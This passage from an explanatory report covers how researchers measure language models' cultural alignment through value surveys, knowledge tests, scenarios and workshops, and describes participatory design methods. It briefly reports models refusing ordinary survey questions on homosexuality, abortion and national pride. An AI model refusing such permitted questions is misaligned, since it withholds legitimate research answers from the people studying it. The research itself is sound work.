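Analysts can check for careless answers by showing the same raters the same output again a few weeks later. Raters with a settled view should mostly repeat their answer, while careless raters will often change it. If every rater has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong answer each time, about 18% will change their answer (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Analysts can use the share who change to estimate the error rate and correct the results. In the joke example, with an error rate of 10%, the true shares would be 75% of members and 12.5% of everyone else, instead of the observed 70% and 20%. Random mistakes therefore make groups look more alike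 than they are, which weakens the argument that group differences are only noise.

Adding raters helps with a different problem, which is chance in who gets picked for the panel. If only 20% of the whole group objected to the joke, fewer than one in 1,000 ten-person panels would have seven or more members who objected. With three-person panels, a majority would object on about one in ten. Researchers who compare small panels across thousands of posts will therefore find many gaps that are due only to chance.

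Asking a rater the same question twice won't reveal a misunderstanding if the rater makes it both times, but clearer guidelines might. A developer can give half the raters the old instructions and the other half a version that explains how to label borderline cases. If the gap between groups narrows under the new instructions, the raters had probably understood the old ones differently, but if it stays at 50 points, differences in values or experience are a more likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues looked for borderline cases in workshops on erasure, which includes denying that a group exists or that its suffering matters. Their 23 participants sorted statements into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. The middle category lets researchers see when people agree that a statement is harmful but disagree about whether to call it erasure.

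Missing context can have a similar effect. When Suvarna and colleagues added invented comments before and after many of their posts, disagreement between group members and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups, so more context does not always reduce disagreement.

A strict guideline can also create agreement by requiring raters to set aside their own views. If the rule allows any joke that contains no threat, all 100 raters could correctly label the joke safe while seven of the ten group members still think it harmful. Developers can detect this disagreement by asking raters separately whether the output breaks the rule and whether they think it is harmful. If many members of a group say that an output follows the rule but is harmful, the developer should reconsider the rule before blaming the raters.

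## How is cultural alignment measured?

Most of the raters in these studies lived in the United States, but companies offer the same chatbots in much of the world. To find out how well a model suits other places, researchers measure its cultural alignment, meaning how closely its outputs match what a cultural group believes or considers proper. They summarise what members of the group think, give the model a comparable task and calculate how close the two results are.

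A high score for Japan means that the model's answers to certain questions resembled those of certain Japanese people. It doesn't show that Japanese users would find the model polite, or that it would express the same values when drafting a letter to a landlord. Researchers use four main types of test:

| Type of test | What the model does | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Value survey | Answers questions about values, sometimes as a person from a named country | Survey answers from that country |
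| Knowledge questions | Answers questions such as when people in a region eat dinner | Answers from people who live there |
| Scenarios | Judges how acceptable a behaviour is in a particular situation | Ratings by people in each society |
| Open-ended answers | Writes freely | Nothing fixed, as members of the culture rate the text |

### Putting a survey to a model

Surveys are the most common method, partly because social scientists have already collected the human answers. The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, politics, family and other subjects in repeated rounds since the 1980s. Its seventh round, from 2017 to 2022, covered 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

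A survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede has 24 questions, including one about how important it is to have a boss you can respect. Researchers turn the answers into scores on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) used 180 of its questions that had complete answers from 15 countries.

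The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries along two dimensions, based on answers to ten survey questions. Countries further to the right put more weight on self-expression (including tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality) and less on survival (economic and physical security). Countries nearer the top are more secular and put less weight on religion, authority and national pride. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the map shows how countries relate to one another and does not rank them.

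### How ten answers become a point

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed language models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They also placed 107 countries and territories on it, using 393,536 sets of answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart combined.

The ten questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's aims and the qualities children should learn. They use different scales, so the first step is to standardise each answer:

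z = (answer − average human answer) ÷ standard deviation of human answers

Suppose people rate how justifiable homosexuality is at 4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 10 gets a z-score of 2, meaning its answer is two standard deviations above the average.

The next step uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that best capture how people differ. Tao and colleagues calculated the weights from human answers alone and applied them to the models. The first two sums, PC1 and PC2, become the two axes after rescaling to match the published map:

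x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

To place a country, researchers average its respondents' positions within each survey year, then average the yearly results. The distance between a model and a country is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²), and researchers read a shorter distance as closer alignment. A model with a PC1 of 1.5 and a PC2 of 0.3 lands at about (3.1, 0.5). An imaginary country at (2.5, 1.3) is 1.0 away and another at (−0.5, −1.0) is 3.9 away, so the model counts as much better aligned with the first.

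The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models can land on the same point while answering several questions differently. Some questions also make little sense for a model, which has never signed a petition and has no nationality to be proud of. Its answers to those questions have to be a kind of role play.

### Where the GPT models landed

Tao and colleagues put the ten questions to five GPT models in English. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", and for all but GPT-3 they averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. They then repeated the test for each country, telling the model that it was born and lived there. The table leaves out GPT-3.

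| Model | Closest countries | Furthest country | Average distance with no country named | Average distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, Norway, Denmark | Jordan | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, Iceland, New Zealand | Jordan | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, Switzerland, Iceland | Jordan | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | Jordan | 2.42 | 1.57 |

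When the prompts named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from those of African and Islamic ones. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied much more on the secular axis. Tao and colleagues suggest that the pattern could come from the English prompts, the training text, the developers' values or feedback from human raters, but their test can't separate these causes.

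Naming the country tests steerability, which is how reliably a model can be prompted to take a specified cultural perspective. Doing so brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries and cut its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but it increased the distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem. Naming Britain, Canada or the United States changed models' answers a lot but often barely improved the match. Models seem to handle large contrasts between countries better than small ones.

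### Do later tests agree?

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. It could place ten of them, all in the self-expression half of the map. That supports Tao and colleagues' main result, but being in the same half is a much looser match than being next to Finland. Two small Chinese models scored so high on the secular axis that they fell outside the plotted area. Exact positions also deserve little weight, since changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units.

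The other two models refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, did not answer the question about national pride. The map therefore leaves out models that decline the most contested questions, and Nguyen and Ahmad expect safety training to make such refusals more common.

Chinese models provide a harder test because Chinese regulations require them to embody socialist values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. The researchers used a questionnaire about moral values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them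 in Chinese or telling them they were from China reduced this tendency only slightly.

The Western lean holds across many developers, but it may depend on the model and the type of question. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used debate statements instead of survey questions and found that the Chinese model Qwen closely matched Hofstede's scores for China. DeepSeek, also Chinese, did not match them, and it resembled the American models on power distance.

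Raw distance can also make a model look better than it is. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave Hofstede's survey to ten models, asking each to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers for all 20 clustered around a moderate middle. Those for India were closest to the country's real scores, but mainly because India is near the global average. The researchers therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. Under this formula, a model that always gave the global average would score 1. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Only five of the 20 countries scored above 1, so for the other 15 the models' answers were less accurate than the global average would have been.

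### Questions about everyday life

Knowledge tests cover what people do rather than what they value. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended an earlier test to 33 language-place pairs, such as Basque in the Basque Country. Native speakers had written the original questions, on subjects such as food, sport, work and holidays. Translators and local teams then adapted them for the new places, where each team leader recruited at least five native speakers to answer without a search engine or language model.

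GPT-4.1 averaged 93% on multiple-choice questions but 60% on short-answer questions. Its short-answer score was 85% in English for Singapore, 65% in Arabic for Egypt and 31% in Arabic for Morocco. The multiple-choice questions are easier partly because the wrong options come from other regions, so a model only has to recognise the local one.

Software marked the short answers by looking for an exact match, after allowing for spelling and grammar. This can be too strict. People who checked one team's Persian answers gave its system a score 18 percentage points higher than the software had. In the multiple-choice test, the correct answer is the one that most local respondents gave, which could mean only two or three people because there were so few respondents.

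### Judging behaviour in scenarios

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested models on social norms in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used an existing survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted each scenario's average rating in each society.

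All four models made societies look too similar. Their predictions varied between societies only 43–49% as much as the real ratings did, so where two societies differed by one point, a model would typically predict a gap of less than half a point. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with the correlation between predicted and real ratings across societies averaging only 0.23–0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over behaviour considered vulgar.

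The survey sample was not representative, since on average 70% of the respondents in each society were students. That probably doesn't explain the result, because students' average ratings were almost identical to everyone's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own predictions for the United States, but they weren't especially close to Americans' actual ratings.

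### Rating what a model writes

A model can pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test and still write something no local person would say. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on 59 open-ended questions, using three types of prompt, and native experts scored 1,415 answers. They judged whether the cultural content was true, how rich it was, whether the Igbo read well and whether the answer suited the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored five times as high on cultural knowledge as the next best model. An automated judge rated the truth and richness of the answers much higher than the experts did, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate what the models know.

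In the Indian health benchmark by Hamna and colleagues, the people who wrote the questions also rated the answers. They earned 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each rating. All 15 were aged 19 to 36 and regularly used chatbots, and 14 had been to university. They could judge the language well, but an older villager who has never used a chatbot might want different things from the answers.

### Country, average and language

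Most of these tests treat a country as a culture. Ousidhoum and colleagues admit that anthropologists use the word more broadly, but say that the narrower definition makes the work feasible. Treating countries as cultures can lead to odd substitutions, as when *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* used Slovak answers to represent Polish culture because the latest World Values Survey data had none from Poland.

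Cultural alignment is even harder to measure for migrants. The Somali-speaking parents at the clinic live under different conditions from people in Somalia, and a national survey of the country they live in would include very few of them. Models may also represent some groups within a country better than others. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models matched the health attitudes of internet users, and of people with more education and income, more closely than those of others.

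Most tests also use the average opinion as the target. If 80% of a country's people rate something 1 out of 10 and 20% rate it 10, the average is 2.8. A model that answers 3 would get an almost perfect score, even though nobody gave that answer. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale avoid this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* by comparing the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread in the population. Averages can also mislead when opinions in different countries overlap. On Haslett and colleagues' moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

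The language of the prompt also affects models' answers. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models judged the same description of depression to be more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. The effect of language can vary by topic. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), switching between the two languages that differed most moved all 11 models in the same direction on public transport, but the gap shrank or reversed on other political topics.

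Prompting in the local language is more realistic for many users, while prompting only in English avoids differences caused by translation. Neither choice solves the problem of telling apart countries that share a language. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, local-language prompts modestly improved the models' predictions, but none of the four models captured the real differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

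### When the majority view harms a minority

A higher alignment score is not always an improvement. One of the ten questions on the map asks how justifiable homosexuality is. In a country where most people answer "never", a model gets closer to the average by saying the same, including to gay users. A small group has little effect on that average, just as it has little effect on a majority vote among raters. In Haslett and colleagues' study, the question about homosexuality contributed most to the gap between the models and Chinese respondents. Training a model to match those respondents better would probably mean training it to disapprove of homosexuality more.

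Some argue for matching the majority because the alternative is not neutral. Haslett and colleagues point out that a few American companies decide what counts as harm for hundreds of millions of people, and that training a model to be "harmless" builds in assumptions about what harm is. Tao and colleagues add that people who write with a model's help may end up expressing values they don't hold. A user in Amman, for example, could reasonably object to a writing assistant that makes their emails reflect Finnish values.

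Much of this conflict goes away if developers distinguish between a model knowing a norm and endorsing it. Eriksson and colleagues asked models to predict how people would react. Accurate predictions would help a gay man in a conservative town decide whom to come out to, but he gains nothing from a model that shares his neighbours' disapproval. Low scores on knowledge and prediction tests are therefore a clear fault, while distance on a values map may not be. Users also differ from the majority in less serious ways, and *Whose Norms?* (2026) tests what models do when a cultural norm conflicts with what the people involved prefer.

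Sometimes a model has to take a position, such as when a parent asks whether to smack a child. In the World Values Survey, Chinese respondents rated corporal punishment as more justifiable than Americans did, and the models' answers were closer to the Americans'. The survey interviews only adults, so neither country's average includes children's views. Developers could match local opinion on most subjects and make exceptions where doing so would harm a minority, but they would have to decide which subjects to exempt.

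## Can measurements of cultural alignment be trusted?

A developer who wants a model to follow local opinion on some subjects but not others needs scores that reflect the model. If reversing the order of the answer options changes a score, the score reflects the test at least as much as the model. Two studies have measured how much cultural alignment scores depend on the test, and both found serious problems.

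### Three assumptions

Khan and colleagues identified three assumptions behind research that puts surveys to language models:

- Stability: a model's cultural alignment stays much the same when researchers change the form of a question but not its meaning.
- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will also match it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective.

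They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which date from 2024 or early 2025.

To test stability, they asked each model 180 survey questions and changed only the layout. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the model had to reply with either the number of an option or its text. Changing the layout often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model only has to move one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions to shift by 0.11 on average.

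The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because the order of options also affects people's answers, and Khan and colleagues did not measure by how much. But showing that a model resembles Turkey more than Mexico requires a test whose errors are smaller than the differences between countries.

Models might have steadier preferences when they make decisions than when they describe their values, so the researchers also built a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, or 600 in total. The five models then rated the letters under varying conditions.

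| What the researchers changed | Dimensions on which ratings shifted significantly |
|---|---|
| Rating two letters together or separately | 3 of 6 |
| Using a scale with four, five or six points | 5 of 6 |
| Playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 3 of 6 |

Fourteen of the 24 tests showed significant shifts, when chance alone would produce about one. Ratings on power distance were fairly steady, and only the number of points on the scale clearly affected them. The task isn't a pure test of culture, since a letter rewritten to sound short-term may just be a worse letter. But a difference in quality can't explain why ratings of the same letters changed.

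To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer dimensions. With only a few, the results were close to random. The same happened with real people's scores, so this failure has more to do with culture than with language models. People in two countries can agree about hierarchy but disagree about saving for the future. Even a perfectly stable model could therefore match a country on a narrow test and differ from it on most other things.

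### How far can a prompt steer a model?

Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each country. They divided the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers by the average distance between people in different countries. The ratio was 6.14 with a standard prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that software had improved using some of the real answers. Someone estimating Nigerian opinion would have done better to use another country's answers than to ask a model to answer as a Nigerian. Some distance is unavoidable, because a national average can fall between two options and the model has to pick one. By a rough calculation, though, a model that always picked the nearest option would score below 1.

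This seems to conflict with Tao and colleagues, who found that naming a country usually moved GPT models closer to that country on the values map. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated that test on five models whose weights anyone can download, including Llama 4 and GPT-OSS. Naming a country again reduced the distance but didn't remove it. Optimised prompts beat handwritten ones in most cases.

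Both results can be right. Naming a country tends to move a model's answers toward that country's but leaves a noticeable gap. The map is also a less strict test, because errors on ten questions can cancel out when researchers combine the answers into two coordinates, while a distance across 180 questions includes every error.

Steering can have side effects too. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three open models towards four cultures, using prompts, direct changes to the models' internal activity, or both. Pushing a model along one axis of the values map also shifted it along the other. People's answers on the two axes are also correlated, so part of this shift may be realistic. But a developer who wanted a model to sound more religious might also change its answers about gender equality.

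### What happens when a model can say "no preference"

Small choices of format can also create a striking result. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices between pairs of outcomes to calculate exchange rates between human lives in different countries. It reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's apparent preferences between countries depended on forcing it to choose. They asked it whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another, using every pairing of 11 countries in both orders. When all four possible answers expressed a preference, GPT-4o's choices produced a ranking of countries. When they added a fifth answer, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

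Those neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased. A hospital manager can sincerely say that all patients matter equally and still favour some of them when beds run short, and a forced choice may reveal that tendency. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original method exactly. Still, a study of this kind should report both formats, because a reader who saw only the forced choices would not know that the model gave neutral answers when it could.

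### More noise than signal

Nguyen and Ahmad, writing in August 2026, tried to measure how much of a model's answer is noise. They put the ten questions behind the values map to 12 models and calculated three standard deviations for each question:

- Seed noise is the variation in one model's answers when researchers run the same prompt ten times with different random numbers.
- Prompt noise is the variation in its answers across 30 versions of the instructions, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and blunt) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person".
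- Signal is the spread between the average answers of the different models.

The noise-to-signal ratio is then:

ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) ÷ signal

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, or 42%. Another three pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two.

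Suppose a model has seed noise of 0.4 and prompt noise of 0.8 on a question where the signal is 1.0. Adding the noises gives (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 1.0 = 1.2, so the measurement fails. But independent errors partly cancel out, and the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives √(0.16 + 0.64) ÷ 1.0 = 0.89, so the measurement passes.

Nguyen and Ahmad describe adding the sources of noise as conservative because it gives the highest possible figure for the combined noise. Fewer measurements pass as a result, which is cautious for someone deciding whether to rely on a particular measurement but favors the claim that many measurements fail. Applying the square-root formula to their published figures leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs (32%) above 1, which is still a lot of failures but a quarter fewer than they reported.

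The researchers ran GPT-4o's 30 prompt versions with random sampling switched on, so its prompt noise already includes some seed noise. Adding the two together counts some seed noise twice, which pushes GPT-4o's ratios up. The researchers could not vary the seed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded its seed noise as zero, which probably makes its ratios too low.

The definition of signal matters more, because signal here means the spread between models, not between human cultures. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Swedish-sounding answer, the signal would be close to zero and even a little noise would push the ratio above 1, although the finding that models answer like Swedes would be reliable. In the worked example, if national averages had a standard deviation of 2.0, the square-root formula would give a ratio of only 0.45 against that spread. The published ratio therefore shows whether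 a question can distinguish between models. To find out whether the question can show which country a model resembles, researchers would have to divide by the spread between countries.

Refusals, such as Llama 3.1-8B's on homosexuality and abortion, need to be handled separately, because an analyst could mistake them for perfect consistency. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also distort the results. Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused the original question about how important God is. The new wording had the highest median ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they returned to the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

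### The tilt survives, the coordinates do not

The general lean towards Western, self-expressive values holds up well. The average position of the ten models Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map was only 0.39 units from their reference point, taken from Tao and colleagues. Friendly and blunt instructions both pushed the models, on average, further towards self-expression, so the lean doesn't depend on a neutral tone. The five models Eren and colleagues tested also lean this way. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, which may have contributed to the lean, though Haslett and colleagues found that prompting in Chinese made little difference.

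The evidence supports saying that a model leans Western, but not that it is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same company and model family, yet they landed about 3 units apart. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units, which was the largest shift for any model and is comparable to the distance between some countries, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

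Most of this evidence comes from old models. Of the 12 that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 dates from 2026, and nine have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by current standards. Newer models may be steadier, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative versions of the instructions. The changes were mostly small, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

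### Asking the same question many times

The simplest remedy is to repeat the measurement. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and varied how they produced their answers. A model can choose the most probable next word every time, or it can pick at random among the likely ones, as chatbots normally do. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering and picked at random, its mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022, similar to the difference between two Western countries. When it always chose the most probable word, the figure was 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran.

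Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer and collecting at least 100 randomly sampled answers to each question. Most earlier studies used between one and ten. Averaging 100 answers cuts random error to a tenth, so the seed noise of 0.4 in the worked example would shrink to 0.04. But averaging doesn't reduce prompt noise if all 100 answers come from the same prompt. Researchers would also have to vary the wording and tone, and decide which versions to include before seeing the results.

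Even a very precise average can mislead, because it doesn't show which opinions people tend to hold together. For example, those who want religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how closely the models reproduced these connections. The Mistral setup with the best averages matched what Americans think on average, but it scored 1.62 for its distance from them on this measure. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.95.

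Nguyen and Ahmad suggest dropping questions on which noise exceeds signal. For the typical model in their study, that would remove four of the ten questions. The abortion question would be dropped for six of the 11 models that have a ratio for it, and a values test without the most contested questions would make cultures look more alike than they are. Khan and colleagues propose that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results. This would stop researchers from choosing a format after seeing which one gives the most interesting answer, but it wouldn't make the models' answers steadier.

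### Testing real tasks

People usually ask chatbots to write things, not to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, and a chatbot's apparent values may depend on what it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries on six traits, including which is more democratic and which has "better vibes". The models compared 15 countries while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also answered the same questions without any task.

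The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, making 300 comparisons. The setting significantly changed the models' choices in 37% of all comparisons, and in 31% of those about democracy and life expectancy, even though models could draw on facts for these traits. These effects were far larger than the effects of paraphrasing the question. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive and Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least.

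When asked without a task, all five models favoured countries in the Global North more than they did on average, so the usual survey method may exaggerate this bias. Trhlik and colleagues also re-examined the exchange rates between lives. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes held across tasks, but the median shift in the exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in one region as worth two in another when writing a news article, a shift of that size would make it worth either about five or about 0.8 in a video script.

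Realistic tasks can also reveal gaps in knowledge that multiple-choice questions miss. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* tested models on the same 59 questions in both forms. GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97% and 26%.

A realistic test, however, mostly provides evidence about one task. The clinic with Somali-speaking patients would learn much more from running a few hundred real questions about fever in both languages than from looking up its chatbot's position on a values map. But those results would be weak evidence of how the same model writes a school essay, and someone would still have to judge the answers.

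### Thick evaluation

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished thin descriptions, such as reporting that someone closed one eye, from thick ones, which would explain what the person meant by the wink. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of cultural representation are thin. They had 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India write prompts for pictures of their own cultures and assess the results individually. The participants then discussed the pictures in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately did not define "good representation", and participants looked for five kinds of fault.

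| Fault | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Something is incorrect | The AI model could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
| Something is missing | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed beaches |
| The picture is not specific | Women in Pakistan wore clothes that looked more Arab |
| The parts don't fit together | Women at a press club, where women go to protest, looked dressed for a picnic |
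| The connotations are wrong | All the Pakistani men had beards, which suggested a Western stereotype |

Software could check the shape of a tower against photographs. The other faults are much harder to spot without knowing how people live, and participants sometimes struggled to explain what was wrong beyond saying "there's a vibe". A written guideline would probably miss faults like that.

Discussion also revealed disagreements about what the pictures should show, which a survey score would have averaged together. In Pakistan, one participant wanted women in traditional dress because it represented most of the culture, while another wanted one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". A participant from Kashmir pointed out that women in headscarves are the majority there, though they may add diversity to pictures of other places.

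The workshops used about 148 hours of participants' time, not counting translation, transcription or analysis, and covered three countries and one type of output. They produced themes rather than a score, so a developer would have to hold more workshops to find out whether the next model was better. Qadri and colleagues accept that the method is hard to scale and want developers to use it alongside thin tests. For example, workshops could establish which faults matter to people, and thin tests could then count the ones that are easy to recognise.

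### Do members of a culture agree?

No second group assessed the same pictures, so nobody knows whether another 37 people would have found the same faults. Studies that do compare raters from the same place have had mixed results. In six parts of Asia, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, had three local raters judge AI answers to questions about pictures. In one example, a user shows the model a clock and asks "Should I gift this?" The Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral, so a cheerful yes would be harmless but inappropriate.

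Raters in Bangladesh and Singapore agreed very closely on safety and appropriateness, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.91. In Taiwan, Pakistan and India, alpha was between 0.35 and 0.65. Korean raters agreed closely on English prompts (above 0.9) but much less on Korean ones (about 0.5). This gap may be due to the raters rather than the language, because paid raters with a median age of 35 judged the English version, while nine members of the research team, mostly graduate students, judged the Korean one.

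For Arabic, *FanarGuard* (2025) reports moderate agreement among raters on cultural alignment, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63 to 0.66 between each rater and the average of the other two. In the Igbo study, one linguist scored all the open-ended answers because the researchers could not afford more raters, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

Raters from one culture may disagree because views within it really differ, or agree only because they have similar backgrounds. The Hindi and Tamil panels in India each had four members, all Hindu, so they could have agreed perfectly on something that Indian Muslims would dispute.

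Replacing human raters with software doesn't solve this. In the Igbo study, the automated judge's ratings closely matched the linguist's on language quality (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly matched them on whether the cultural content was true (below 0.12). Developers can automate the language ratings, which need the least cultural knowledge. For the rest, they could have a second panel from the same culture judge some of the same outputs. If the two panels' average scores differ by ten points, a five-point improvement in the next model's score may only reflect a change of raters.

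## Which participatory methods do health research and technology design use?

Panels of raters can score a model's outputs, but somebody else has usually chosen which problems they score. Health researchers and technology designers have spent about fifty years finding ways to share that kind of choice, and AI projects have borrowed most of their participatory methods from these two fields. The methods let participants make very different decisions, though they can look alike because nearly all of them involve workshops.

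### From cardboard computers to patient panels

Scandinavian participatory design began in the early 1970s, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard studied how computers were changing members' jobs. Unions in Sweden and Denmark soon ran similar projects. In the 1980s, newspaper workers in the UTOPIA project acted out their jobs with plywood and cardboard mock-ups of page-layout equipment, so they could criticise a design before anyone paid to build it. Designers in such projects usually start by watching people work. Workers and designers then build a rough version, try it on realistic tasks and revise it several times. The workers get a say in the tool and in how it will change their jobs. Managers in the early Scandinavian projects had to take workers seriously because unions had won rights to negotiate over new technology.

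A developer can use cardboard mock-ups without giving users bargaining power. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, distinguish participatory design from user-centred design, in which users influence a product mainly so that it suits their needs and tasks. For example, a nurse in a user-centred project might get a confusing alarm changed, while a nurse in a participatory project should also be able to ask whether the ward needs the alarm.

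Value sensitive design comes from American computing research of the 1990s led by Batya Friedman, who also drew the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders. Designers work out whom a system affects and which values are at stake, such as privacy or fairness. They interview or observe those people and examine how particular technical features help or hinder the values. They move between these tasks as the design develops. The method makes designers look for people they might have missed. But it doesn't require them to hand over any decision, so a team could follow it faithfully, learn that most affected people object, and launch anyway.

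Community-based participatory research grew out of the action research of the 1940s and later Latin American work with poor communities. American public health researchers set out its principles in the 1990s. A community and a research team agree on a problem, choose the methods, collect and interpret the data, and act on the results. They often agree in writing on who owns the data. In principle the community shares in every decision, including the choice of problem, so this method gives participants more control than the others do. Building the necessary trust takes years.

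Patient and public involvement is the usual term in British health research. INVOLVE, a national advisory group set up in 1996, defined it as research "with" or "by" members of the public rather than "to" or "for" them (cited in Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026, *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer*). Patients may help write a funding application, sit on a steering committee, rewrite a consent form or interview participants. Because the term covers everything from one comment on a leaflet to joint leadership of a study, readers can infer very little from it about how much power patients and the public have over decisions.

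### Choosing ten questions

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative set up in 2004, has a much more exact procedure. It runs priority-setting partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians choose the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition or type of care. A partnership usually takes a year or more.

Suppose several clinics ran a priority-setting exercise on chatbots that answer patients' questions about symptoms. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, chaired by an independent adviser, would first set the scope, which might include advice about children and exclude appointment booking. The group would then publish an open survey inviting people to say in their own words what they want to know, because a fixed list of options would limit them to what the group had already thought of.

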